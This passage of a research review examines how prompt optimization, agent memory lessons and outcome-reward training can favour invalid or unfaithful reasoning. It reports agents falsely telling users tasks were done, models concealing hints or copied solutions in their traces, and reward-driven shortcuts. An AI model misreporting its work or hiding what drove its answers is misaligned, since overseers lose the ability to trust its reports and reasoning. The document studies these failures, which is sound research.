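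Each model also optimized its own prompt. Llama2-70B's highest-scoring prompt became known as the Star Trek prompt, because it presents the maths problem as a spaceship's voyage and starts the answer as a captain's log. With this prompt, the model solved 33 of the 50 problems used for the optimization, but only 26 of 50 others, compared with 30 of those others with no added message. The difference of four problems could be chance, but these figures are not evidence that pretending to be on a starship makes a model better at maths. The prompt was selected for its high score on the first 50 problems, so some of that score was probably luck.

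Continuous prompts show a more extreme mismatch between what a prompt appears to mean and what it does. A continuous prompt is a list of numbers, adjusted by training, that replaces words at the start of the model's input. To interpret one, researchers can replace each group of numbers with the nearest word. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained prompts to do a task well while staying close to a chosen text. For example, a prompt that correctly classified film reviews could read as an instruction to reverse their sentiment. They tested five classification tasks with 62 irrelevant texts, including the definitions of other tasks and random sentences. The prompts could usually match at least 94% of the chosen words while losing under 2% of the accuracy.

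The model receives numbers that lie near the sentence's words but have a different effect. It never receives the sentence itself, so this isn't a case of a false sentence helping. In the terms used for explanations, reading the numbers as that sentence is unfaithful. Khashabi and colleagues also imposed the odd texts on purpose, so their experiment shows that optimization can produce such results, but not that it tends to.

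### An exception that survived optimization

The rule about logic puzzles removed a true exception from the model's instructions. We might expect optimizers to do this often, since losing something the score doesn't measure doesn't lower the score. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* with three widely used optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, and registered their hypotheses and tests before the main runs.

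The starting prompts for answering questions from a text required more than a correct answer. The model had to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain the answer, keep its answer to 20 words and use a set format. On one task, HotpotQA, it also had to cite the relevant paragraphs. The score given to the optimizers counted only correct answers, and all the training questions had answers. An instruction never to reply "UNANSWERABLE" would therefore not have lowered the score and might have raised it.

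The damage looked severe at first. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19% to 41–54%, but the share of unanswerable questions to which the model correctly replied "UNANSWERABLE" fell from 89% to 22–58%. The model also violated the citation and length requirements more often.

Most of this happened because Han and Kim had limited the model's output to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The optimized prompts made the model reason before it answered, so many outputs ended before the answer appeared, and Han and Kim counted a missing answer as breaking every content requirement. When they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and kept the prompts unchanged, the model correctly replied "UNANSWERABLE" 88% to 90% of the time. Correct answers to the other questions rose further, to between 55% and 64%. The model still often broke the instruction to output only the formatted answer,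 because it put its reasoning first.

Three optimizers had an incentive to remove a true exception, but none did so in a way that affected the results. The starting prompt stated this exception explicitly, whereas the default prompts in the Web of Lies experiments were brief instructions to answer the question. The searches were also small, with at most ten distinct prompts in a run, so they had few chances to find a harmful shortcut. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every optimized prompt has sacrificed truth for a higher score.

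### Lessons that help whatever their content

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Many agents now write a short lesson after each task and read the relevant lessons before later tasks. Designers usually measure whether the whole memory of lessons raises the success rate, which doesn't show whether the content of the lessons causes the improvement.

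Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by damaging the memory. They distorted the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or replaced every word with meaningless symbols. One system they tested, ReasoningBank, gives the agent only lessons and no records of its past actions. Removing the lessons lowered the agent's success rate in all four groups of web tasks. Distorting them or replacing them with symbols made little difference, and the agent sometimes did slightly better than with the original lessons.

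The lessons did improve performance in that experiment, but their truth can't have been the main reason, since a row of symbols worked about as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a block of text, or its style, may explain the improvement. They also found that many lessons were too vague to guide a decision. For example, an agent that would have checked its work anyway does just as well when symbols replace "check your work".

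When Zhao and colleagues replaced the agents' full records of earlier tasks with records of unrelated tasks, performance usually fell sharply. The agents relied much more on specific examples of what to do than on general advice, so we should expect errors in specific guidance to matter more.

### Bad luck that becomes a lesson

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, studied lessons about a specific choice. The experiment used 256 invented worlds, each with a routine task, such as exporting data, and two tools that could do it. A log recorded 180 to 365 earlier runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

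In the main condition, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool happened to fail. A model then used ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log, the failure and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run. One failure should hardly matter, since a tool that has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs would only drop from a 90% success rate to 89.7% after another failure.

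Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson. It did so in only 0.4% of cases when given either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. Every session had the same log, so the lesson added no information about the tools.

The models behind this average differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after the unlucky lesson and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so it is unclear whether the unaffected models wrote better lessons or read them more carefully.

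Some choices of the worse tool were defensible. In half of the worlds, a recent failure might reasonably suggest that the tool was currently broken, and the lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 18 percentage points. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so choosing the worse tool was clearly a mistake. There the lesson raised the rate by only about 4 points.

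The lessons were not always false, either. Nakayashiki prints three that changed a model's choice. Each recommends switching to the other tool after an error during a run, which may be sensible, but the model applied this advice to its first choice in the next run, where it doesn't fit. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lessons led the model to choose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases.

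A test of usefulness wouldn't easily expose such a lesson. Suppose one tool succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. Choosing the worse tool in 11.6% of runs lowers the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a developer would need about 1,300 runs with the lesson and 1,300 without it, all straight after a failure.

Changing how the model writes the lesson worked better. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the model was given the same instruction for successes and failures and could say that nothing needed to change. Neither change had much effect on Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

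Lessons drawn from lucky successes did almost no harm. When an agent had chosen the worse tool and it happened to work, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they were given an irrelevant note. The models were apparently less inclined to overrule the log after a lucky success than after a failure.

### False notes that lowered the score

In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a false note did measurable harm. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. They had no assigned task and kept notes on what they learned. The researchers then gave them one-hour tasks and compared them with agents whose notes were empty.

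The experienced agents generally did better, but not at building the tallest tower. Two of them stacked only 4 blocks, fewer than any of the agents without notes. The notes of one weak builder, Agent 7, contained the false lesson that placing blocks didn't stack them reliably and that it was better to throw them. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this lesson, the agent built significantly taller towers over five runs.

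A note like this can prevent its own correction, because an agent that always throws blocks never finds out that placing them works. Another agent had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, and discovered the error only because it happened to try again from a different height.

The same experiment shows that a true note can also hurt performance. Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent jumps before throwing it. Without its note about this, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point. But when the task was to get as many objects as possible onto that point, it did better without the note, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them.

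A more damaging lesson came from an agent that got the right answer without finding it properly. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web task that asked which of a user's software projects had more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. None did, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it recommended returning "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. Agents then used the lesson on three similar tasks where some projects did pass, but they still answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each task.

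Taken literally, that advice is correct, but it did harm because it gave an answer without a way to check whether the answer applied. Song and colleagues later changed the system so that the lesson writer no longer saw the correct answer directly and lucky successes were no longer treated as good examples. In that version, the lesson explained how to list the projects, sort them by stars and verify the numbers, and agents succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. The researchers point out that the comparison can't show which change mattered.

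Lucky successes of this kind are easy to produce when the scoring program checks only the answer. In one set of web tasks, a model acting as judge concluded that 412 accepted attempts had succeeded for the wrong reasons. In 192 of them, the correct answer included "N/A" and the program accepted the attempt even though the agent had given no final answer.

Song and colleagues also followed two older memory systems through a long series of programming tasks. Both helped at first, but as lessons accumulated, the agents using these systems eventually did worse than agents with no memory. Misleading lessons may be part of the reason, and the number of lessons may be another part, since useful ones become harder to find. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

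### Lessons that stop being true

A lesson can also be true when an agent learns it and false when the agent uses it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail program, then changed one detail of the program without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old name used it again, although the tool's current description listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants.

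Experience mattered most when the documentation was incomplete, for example when it gave task priorities as numbers from 1 to 4 but didn't specify whether 1 or 4 was the highest.

| Agent's earlier experience | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| With the current version | 100% |
| With the version before the change | 23% |

The same kind of experience therefore improved performance by 37 percentage points while it was true and reduced it by 40 once it was false. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time because they rarely looked anything up, while agents without experience succeeded 88% to 100% of the time.

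Whoever selects lessons like these needs to check what happened rather than rely on the agent's report. Among runs with complete documentation and outdated experience, 348 failed, and in 347 of those the agent told the user it had done the task.

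## Reasoning rewarded for right answers: whether the steps are valid

A developer can read every prompt or lesson that a search has kept, but training a model to reason selects among far more reasoning traces than anyone could read, usually by the final answer alone. If this selection favours falsehood, the model should come to answer more questions correctly while fewer of its derivations make sense.

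### Keeping the traces that end correctly

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, an early form of this selection. The researchers showed a model a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for many other problems. They kept the traces that ended in the right answer. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on both sets of traces and repeated the process.

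*Generative Reward Models* (2024) writes the training step as a formula. For a question x, a kept trace r and its answer y, training lowers the average of

−log π(r, y | x)

where π(r, y | x) is the probability that the model would write that trace and that answer. The formula covers every word of the trace, including any wrong steps.

The filter keeps more invalid traces when the right answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons validly on 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, gets all of those right, and guesses on the other 60. About 30 guesses are right, so the filter keeps 70 traces, and 43% of them are invalid. If each question had 100 possible answers, fewer than one guess would be right on average, and under 2% of the kept traces would be invalid. Zelikman and colleagues report that tasks with a high rate of chance success produced many poor rationales, and they left open how to filter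 these out.

Even with yes-or-no questions, the filter in this example raises the share of valid traces from 40% to 57%. It raises the share much less among traces that a model writes after seeing the answer, because the model can attach a known answer to almost any reasoning.

The filter also discards good reasoning that goes wrong near the end. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on larger models' traces that ended in wrong answers. On several tasks, this worked better than training on correct solutions written by people. They suggest that many of the discarded traces contain mostly sound steps, in a style that is easier for a model to learn. Right answers still mattered on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A small Gemma model reached 36% accuracy on it when trained on traces with right answers and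 16% when trained on traces with wrong ones.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gave an early measurement of how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps. People marked errors in solutions to school-level word problems. The "trace error rate" is the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step, and the researchers lowered it from 14.0% to 3.4%. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training with feedback on the steps, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. Every answer in this set is a whole number, which is hard to guess blindly, so much of the faulty reasoning must have been partly right.

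### The argument that rewarding answers improves the steps

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding right answers also teaches valid reasoning. It assumes that a valid reasoning trace is more likely than an invalid one to end in the right answer. Selection from a fixed pool favours true explanations under the same condition.

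They apply it to DeepSeek's method for R1, which scores each trace against others on the same question. If a share p of the traces is valid and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group

average score of valid traces = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

average score of invalid traces = −p(α − β) / σ

Suppose 20% of the traces are valid, and valid traces succeed 90% of the time and invalid ones 30%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.42 and σ is about 0.49. Valid traces then score +0.97 on average and invalid ones −0.24, so Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of valid traces keeps rising.

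The averages do not show that each trace with a correct answer scores +1.18 whether or not its steps are valid. In this example, 57% of those traces are invalid. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern when human raters, helped by automatic checks, judged the steps separately from the answers. Lucky guesses received about as much reward as good solutions, even with two scoring models that other researchers had built to judge individual steps.

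Now suppose that the invalid traces that succeed all use one shortcut that always works on the training questions. The shortcut scores +1.18 on average, more than the valid traces, because valid reasoning still fails one time in ten. At first, both become more common as the traces that fail become rarer. But as the failures disappear, most of the remaining invalid traces use the shortcut, so β rises above α and the shortcut starts to replace valid reasoning. The theorem's assumption can therefore be true when training begins and false later. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold, and that a model can then learn wrong reasoning that happens to give right answers.

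The reward also has little effect on validity if the model can answer well without reasoning. If valid traces succeed 90% of the time and invalid ones 88%, valid traces have almost no advantage.

### Mazes solved with someone else's directions

Testing this in practice requires a task in which a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid and a standard search method called A*. A* keeps a list of squares to explore. It repeatedly picks the square with the lowest total of steps taken so far plus estimated distance to the goal, and adds that square's free neighbours to the list. A trace records each square that the search adds or finishes with, along with those two distances. The checker replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall, finishes with a square that was never on the list, or finds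 a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on mazes alone. Some models trained on traces that matched their mazes. Others trained on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze.

On mazes made of branching corridors without loops, the swapped traces worked about as well as the matching ones. A model trained on paths alone found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with matching traces and 83.3% for one trained with swapped traces, even though the model trained with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the swapped traces worked much better than the matching ones, with 89.1% against 56.2%.

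Valmeekam and colleagues then gave the same models further training with a reward for correct paths:

| Mazes | Traces in original training | Correct paths, before → after reward training | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Matching | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls | Matching | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
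| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the corridor mazes, the model trained on matching traces already wrote a valid trace nearly every time it found a correct path. This remained true as it found more correct paths, so the number of valid traces rose along with accuracy.

The random-wall mazes are the clearest case of a reward making reasoning less valid, rather than merely failing to improve it. Multiplying accuracy by validity shows that the model wrote a correct path with a valid trace for about 46% of mazes before the reward training and 39% after it, while correct paths with invalid traces rose from 11% to 50%. Wen and colleagues' theorem would not lead us to expect the drop in valid traces, because a valid trace in this task leads to a correct path almost by definition. A shortcut that the model came to rely on during training would explain the drop, but the figures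 don't show whether there was one.

The swapped models had no valid traces for the reward to favour.

It is less clear why irrelevant search records help so much. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces. A few swapped traces lowered accuracy, but it recovered as the share grew, and a fully swapped set did at least as well as a fully matching one. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a model learns to disregard the content of traces that never fit, but is still misled by occasional mismatches when most traces do fit.

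### Arithmetic with a step checker

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapping experiment on a different kind of problem and got a different result. They used iGSM, a program that generates arithmetic word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so the result of each calculation is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 23.

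One of their problems is to count the organs in a salt marsh, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees is 3 more than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees, also 21. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which leaves 16. Multiplying by the 21 manatees gives 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

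The checker tests whether a trace uses only quantities it has already defined, calculates each one from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question. Suppose a trace calculates the number of organs in one manatee by adding its 18 ilea to the 21 manatees in the marsh. The sum is still 39 and the final answer is still 14, so an outcome reward would give the trace full marks. The checker rejects it because it has counted manatees as organs.

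The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The training traces were all valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested one of these models on problems with up to 23 operations. With 15 operations, it answered 98.8% correctly, and 0.5% of the correct answers had invalid traces. With 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces.

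Some of these invalid traces may be slips of notation. Of the 750 at the highest level, 352 could not be parsed, including one with a capital U for a quantity defined as a small u. But a little over half had no errors in notation or arithmetic, only in how they used the problem. A reader who checked the arithmetic without going back to the question would have accepted them.

The modular arithmetic also makes lucky answers unusually common. With only 23 possible values, two quantities are often equal, as in the salt marsh, and a wrong value has no effect if the trace later multiplies it by zero. These two coincidences account for 353 of the 377 traces at the highest level that failed because a step used the wrong inputs. With ordinary numbers, fewer such mistakes would lead to right answers.

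At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones ended in the right answer. We calculate from the counts that keeping only the traces with right answers would raise the share of valid traces from 42% to 68%. Wen and colleagues' assumption is true of these traces by a wide margin, but nearly a third of the remaining traces would still be invalid. The experiment involved no reward, so it doesn't show what further rounds of selection would do.

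Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. To make the shuffled traces, they randomly reordered all the words and symbols in a share of each trace's sentences, taken from the start, and left the rest unchanged.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
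| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Shuffling a tenth of the sentences did not reduce accuracy, even on problems longer than any in training, though none of that model's traces passed the checker. The shuffled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the readable part still carried the calculation to its end. A trace can evidently be useful even when parts of it are unreadable, but accuracy fell steeply when the researchers shuffled more.

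The model trained on swapped traces solved 81.7% of the problems within the training range, compared with 87.6% for a model that wrote no trace. Most of those problems were short. The swapped-trace model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 57% of those with nine and 20% of those with fifteen. On the longest problems it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which is right about 15% of the time.

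At 20 operations, valid traces gave five times the accuracy of swapped ones. This is the strongest evidence in either study that a trace's content can matter, and it limits what we can conclude from the mazes.

### Models that have already read a lot

The models in both experiments learned only from mazes or generated sums. Developers usually apply outcome rewards to models that have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many valid derivations.

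Wen and colleagues tested such a model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, before and after reward training on maths. Earlier work had measured the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. By that measure, the model without reward training catches up with the trained one when K is large, which led some researchers to conclude that the reward teaches no new reasoning. But with many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

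Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The difference was less clear on two easier problem sets, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

They also repeated the training and tracked its progress. Among traces with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the start, but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

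This is good evidence that rewarding right answers can improve the steps, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. A smaller language model with 8 billion parameters decided whether each trace was correct. The researchers had it judge each trace several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Reward training may also make traces look more orderly, and if the judge mistook order for validity, it would overstate the improvement.

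Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found more mixed results on 40 puzzle and maths tasks with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They cut each reasoning trace short at different points and made the model answer at once, to measure how much its answer depended on the missing part. They also gave the trace to another model, with and without the question, and checked whether it reached the same answer both times. If it did, the trace was probably clear enough to be understood on its own.

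Reward training lowered the first measure on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a geometry task, the trained model calculated slopes and where two lines meet. In a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy improved while its traces shrank to a vague plan.

Neither measure is the same as validity, since a trace can contain a mistake that the answer depends on. But a vague plan with no worked steps is not a valid derivation. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do such tasks without reasoning, so they trained it to answer directly. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answers scored about 5 percentage points higher on average, so the reward didn't favor better traces on those tasks.

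On eight tasks with poor traces, the researchers first trained the model on 64 traces per task from a stronger model, without the answers. After reward training, another model could rely on the trace alone in about 65% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% without this first step.

By contrast, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that training a model on flawed reasoning before reward training hardly reduced the accuracy of its final answers afterwards. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths traces to which they had added realistic mistakes, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division. When all the traces were corrupted, accuracy averaged 13.8%, compared with 43.6% for clean traces. Reward training then brought both to about 60%.

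After first training on eight short traces with nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the model reached 69.3% with reward training. It reached 60.7% when it started from thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% when it started from none. The researchers conclude that the early traces mainly teach the model how to lay out an answer, and that it learns to reason from the reward.

Misra and colleagues measured only final answers, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. This doesn't establish the title's claim that the model unlearned its corrupted reasoning. School maths is hard to get right by chance, so the model probably did much of the calculation properly. But some of the maze models also reached high accuracy without ever writing a valid trace. Running a step checker on Misra and colleagues' models before and after the reward would show whether their steps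 became valid.

### Why the results differ, and what small models can show

Studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes. If that is enough to find the answer, the trace can contain almost anything, but if the problem needs a long chain of results, each depending on the one before, the model has to write some of them down. Puduppully and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why swapped traces failed on long sums but not on unfamiliar mazes. Their harder sums needed more steps in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size.

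Extra words can also help without meaning anything, because they let the model do more computation. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which rows of identical filler symbols worked nearly as well as real reasoning on a problem whose parts can be solved in parallel. Something similar may have happened in the mazes.

Whether the steps end up valid also depends on the traces a model can already write. The swapped maze models had no valid traces for the reward to strengthen, while Qwen2.5 could already produce sound derivations for some of the competition problems. In Yu and colleagues' study, tasks with clear traces at the start tended to have clear traces at the end.

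The maze models, which are small and trained from scratch, show that right answers don't require valid steps and that rewarding right answers doesn't always make valid steps more common. They can't show how often either problem occurs in a large model. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on matching and swapped maze traces, so the effect is less likely to be limited to tiny models. But mazes may still be an unusual task.

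Increasing a model's size could make its steps more likely or less likely to be valid. A larger model has more valid derivations for the reward to strengthen. But it can probably also solve harder problems without writing anything down, and on those problems the reward would put no pressure on the steps.

Validity fell in both small-model experiments as the problems became harder than those in training, from 99.5% to 68.4% of correct answers in the sums and from 87.9% to 51.8% in the mazes. If large models behave the same way, checking their reasoning on familiar problems will make it look more reliable than it is on hard ones, where people are least able to check the answer themselves.

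## Stated reasons that leave out what drove the answer

A reasoning trace with no wrong steps is still a poor explanation if it leaves out what produced the answer. Researchers usually can't see what produced an answer, but they can introduce a cause themselves and check whether it appears in the trace.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. An experimenter asks the question again, adding that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. This time the model works through the chemistry in its trace, finds a fault with B and answers C. Only the added sentence differed, so it presumably changed the answer, but the trace gives the fault with B as the reason and doesn't mention the professor.

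In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) follows this procedure with 498 questions. An answer counts as influenced only if the model switched to the answer in the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

Some answers would have switched to the hinted option even if the added sentence had contained no hint. Suppose any added sentence makes a model change its answer on 12% of questions, with the changes spread evenly over the three other options. The model will then switch to the hinted option by chance on 4% of questions. If the experimenter counts 24% of answers as influenced by the hint, a sixth of those are chance switches, and a model that reported every real influence would appear to report only about 83%.

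Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct answers to the prompt's worked examples followed a pattern, such as always being option A. The models' answers to the next question followed the pattern too, but their traces gave other reasons.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model by changing its reasoning trace instead of the question. One problem states that 30% of an invented people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so its answer depended on the trace.

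In one experiment, researchers cut a model's reasoning traces short and made it answer at once. On algebra problems, the answer with the full trace differed from the answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it differed less than 10% of the time. A trace that doesn't affect the answer can still be faithful, as when someone knows the answer immediately and then correctly explains why, but the answer doesn't depend on the trace being right.

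By 2025, developers were training models specifically to write long reasoning traces. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

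### Contradictions without a hint

Models might report ordinary influences more reliably than planted hints, which are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differed only in the order of the things compared, so the correct answer was Yes to one and No to the other.

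In one pair of questions, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered No again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Something other than geography biased it towards No, and it never mentioned this bias.

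The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards Yes or No on similar questions. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Before the researchers had thoroughly removed ambiguous questions, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

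Many of the pairs could have an innocent explanation, which is that the wording affects which facts the model recalls. Models often gave different facts in the two versions, such as two release dates for one film. But in a typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts and a different argument, as in the river example.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure in cases without planted hints: traces that name the wrong cause, and traces that name no wrong cause but omit so much that a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do.

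### Measurements from 2026

Young tested 12 models whose developers have published the weights. Overall, the traces acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed an answer, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claims about the wrong answer | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
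|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists it as correct | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These figures are not evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Chen's study, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model.

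For the table, a language model judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method accepted any trace containing certain key words and sent only the rest to a panel of judges. This method gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Most of the traces that failed the stricter first method therefore seem to have mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. A reader of those traces would learn that the hint existed but not how much it affected the answer.

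Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 such models. In 55.4% of cases the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither.

Real influences can be less obvious than a sentence about a professor. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's outlook and then asked for advice, for example on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or from a tool call. When an answer matched the user's outlook, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

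All 15 models recorded this less often for raw material than for summaries, and less often for tool results than for the user's message. The drop for tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model. The models could understand the material, since the 11 that the researchers tested on this identified the outlook it expressed more than 80% of the time.

The experiment is less conclusive about what drove the answers. Between 43% and 58% of them matched the outlook, and some may have matched by chance, since every scenario had versions for two opposing outlooks. If the information had no effect on an answer, a trace that doesn't mention it leaves out nothing that drove the answer. But chance matches alone wouldn't obviously explain the differences between tools and messages, because the text was identical in both.

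### When the scorer sees only the text

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the explanation, but developers also train models to write responses that people prefer. A reward model, which predicts those preferences, often scores the responses. Its input includes the response but not the process that produced it, so its score can reflect whether an explanation looks right but not whether it is faithful.

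In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show how this can favour unfaithful explanations. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model algebra problems together with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. The model's success rate was still 18 percentage points higher than when the relevant solution was missing, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book rose by less than 2 points.

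The reward model scored correct answers above incorrect ones, but gave lower scores to correct answers that came with an admission of using the solution. A response therefore scored highest if it used the solution without mentioning it. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses, instead of taking a single one, raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the rate of admissions from 2.7% to 1.7%.

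The number of admissions fell from about seven to four on 254 problems. Selection also improved accuracy when the solution was missing, so the benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. Much of the improvement evidently came from picking better answers rather than more copying.

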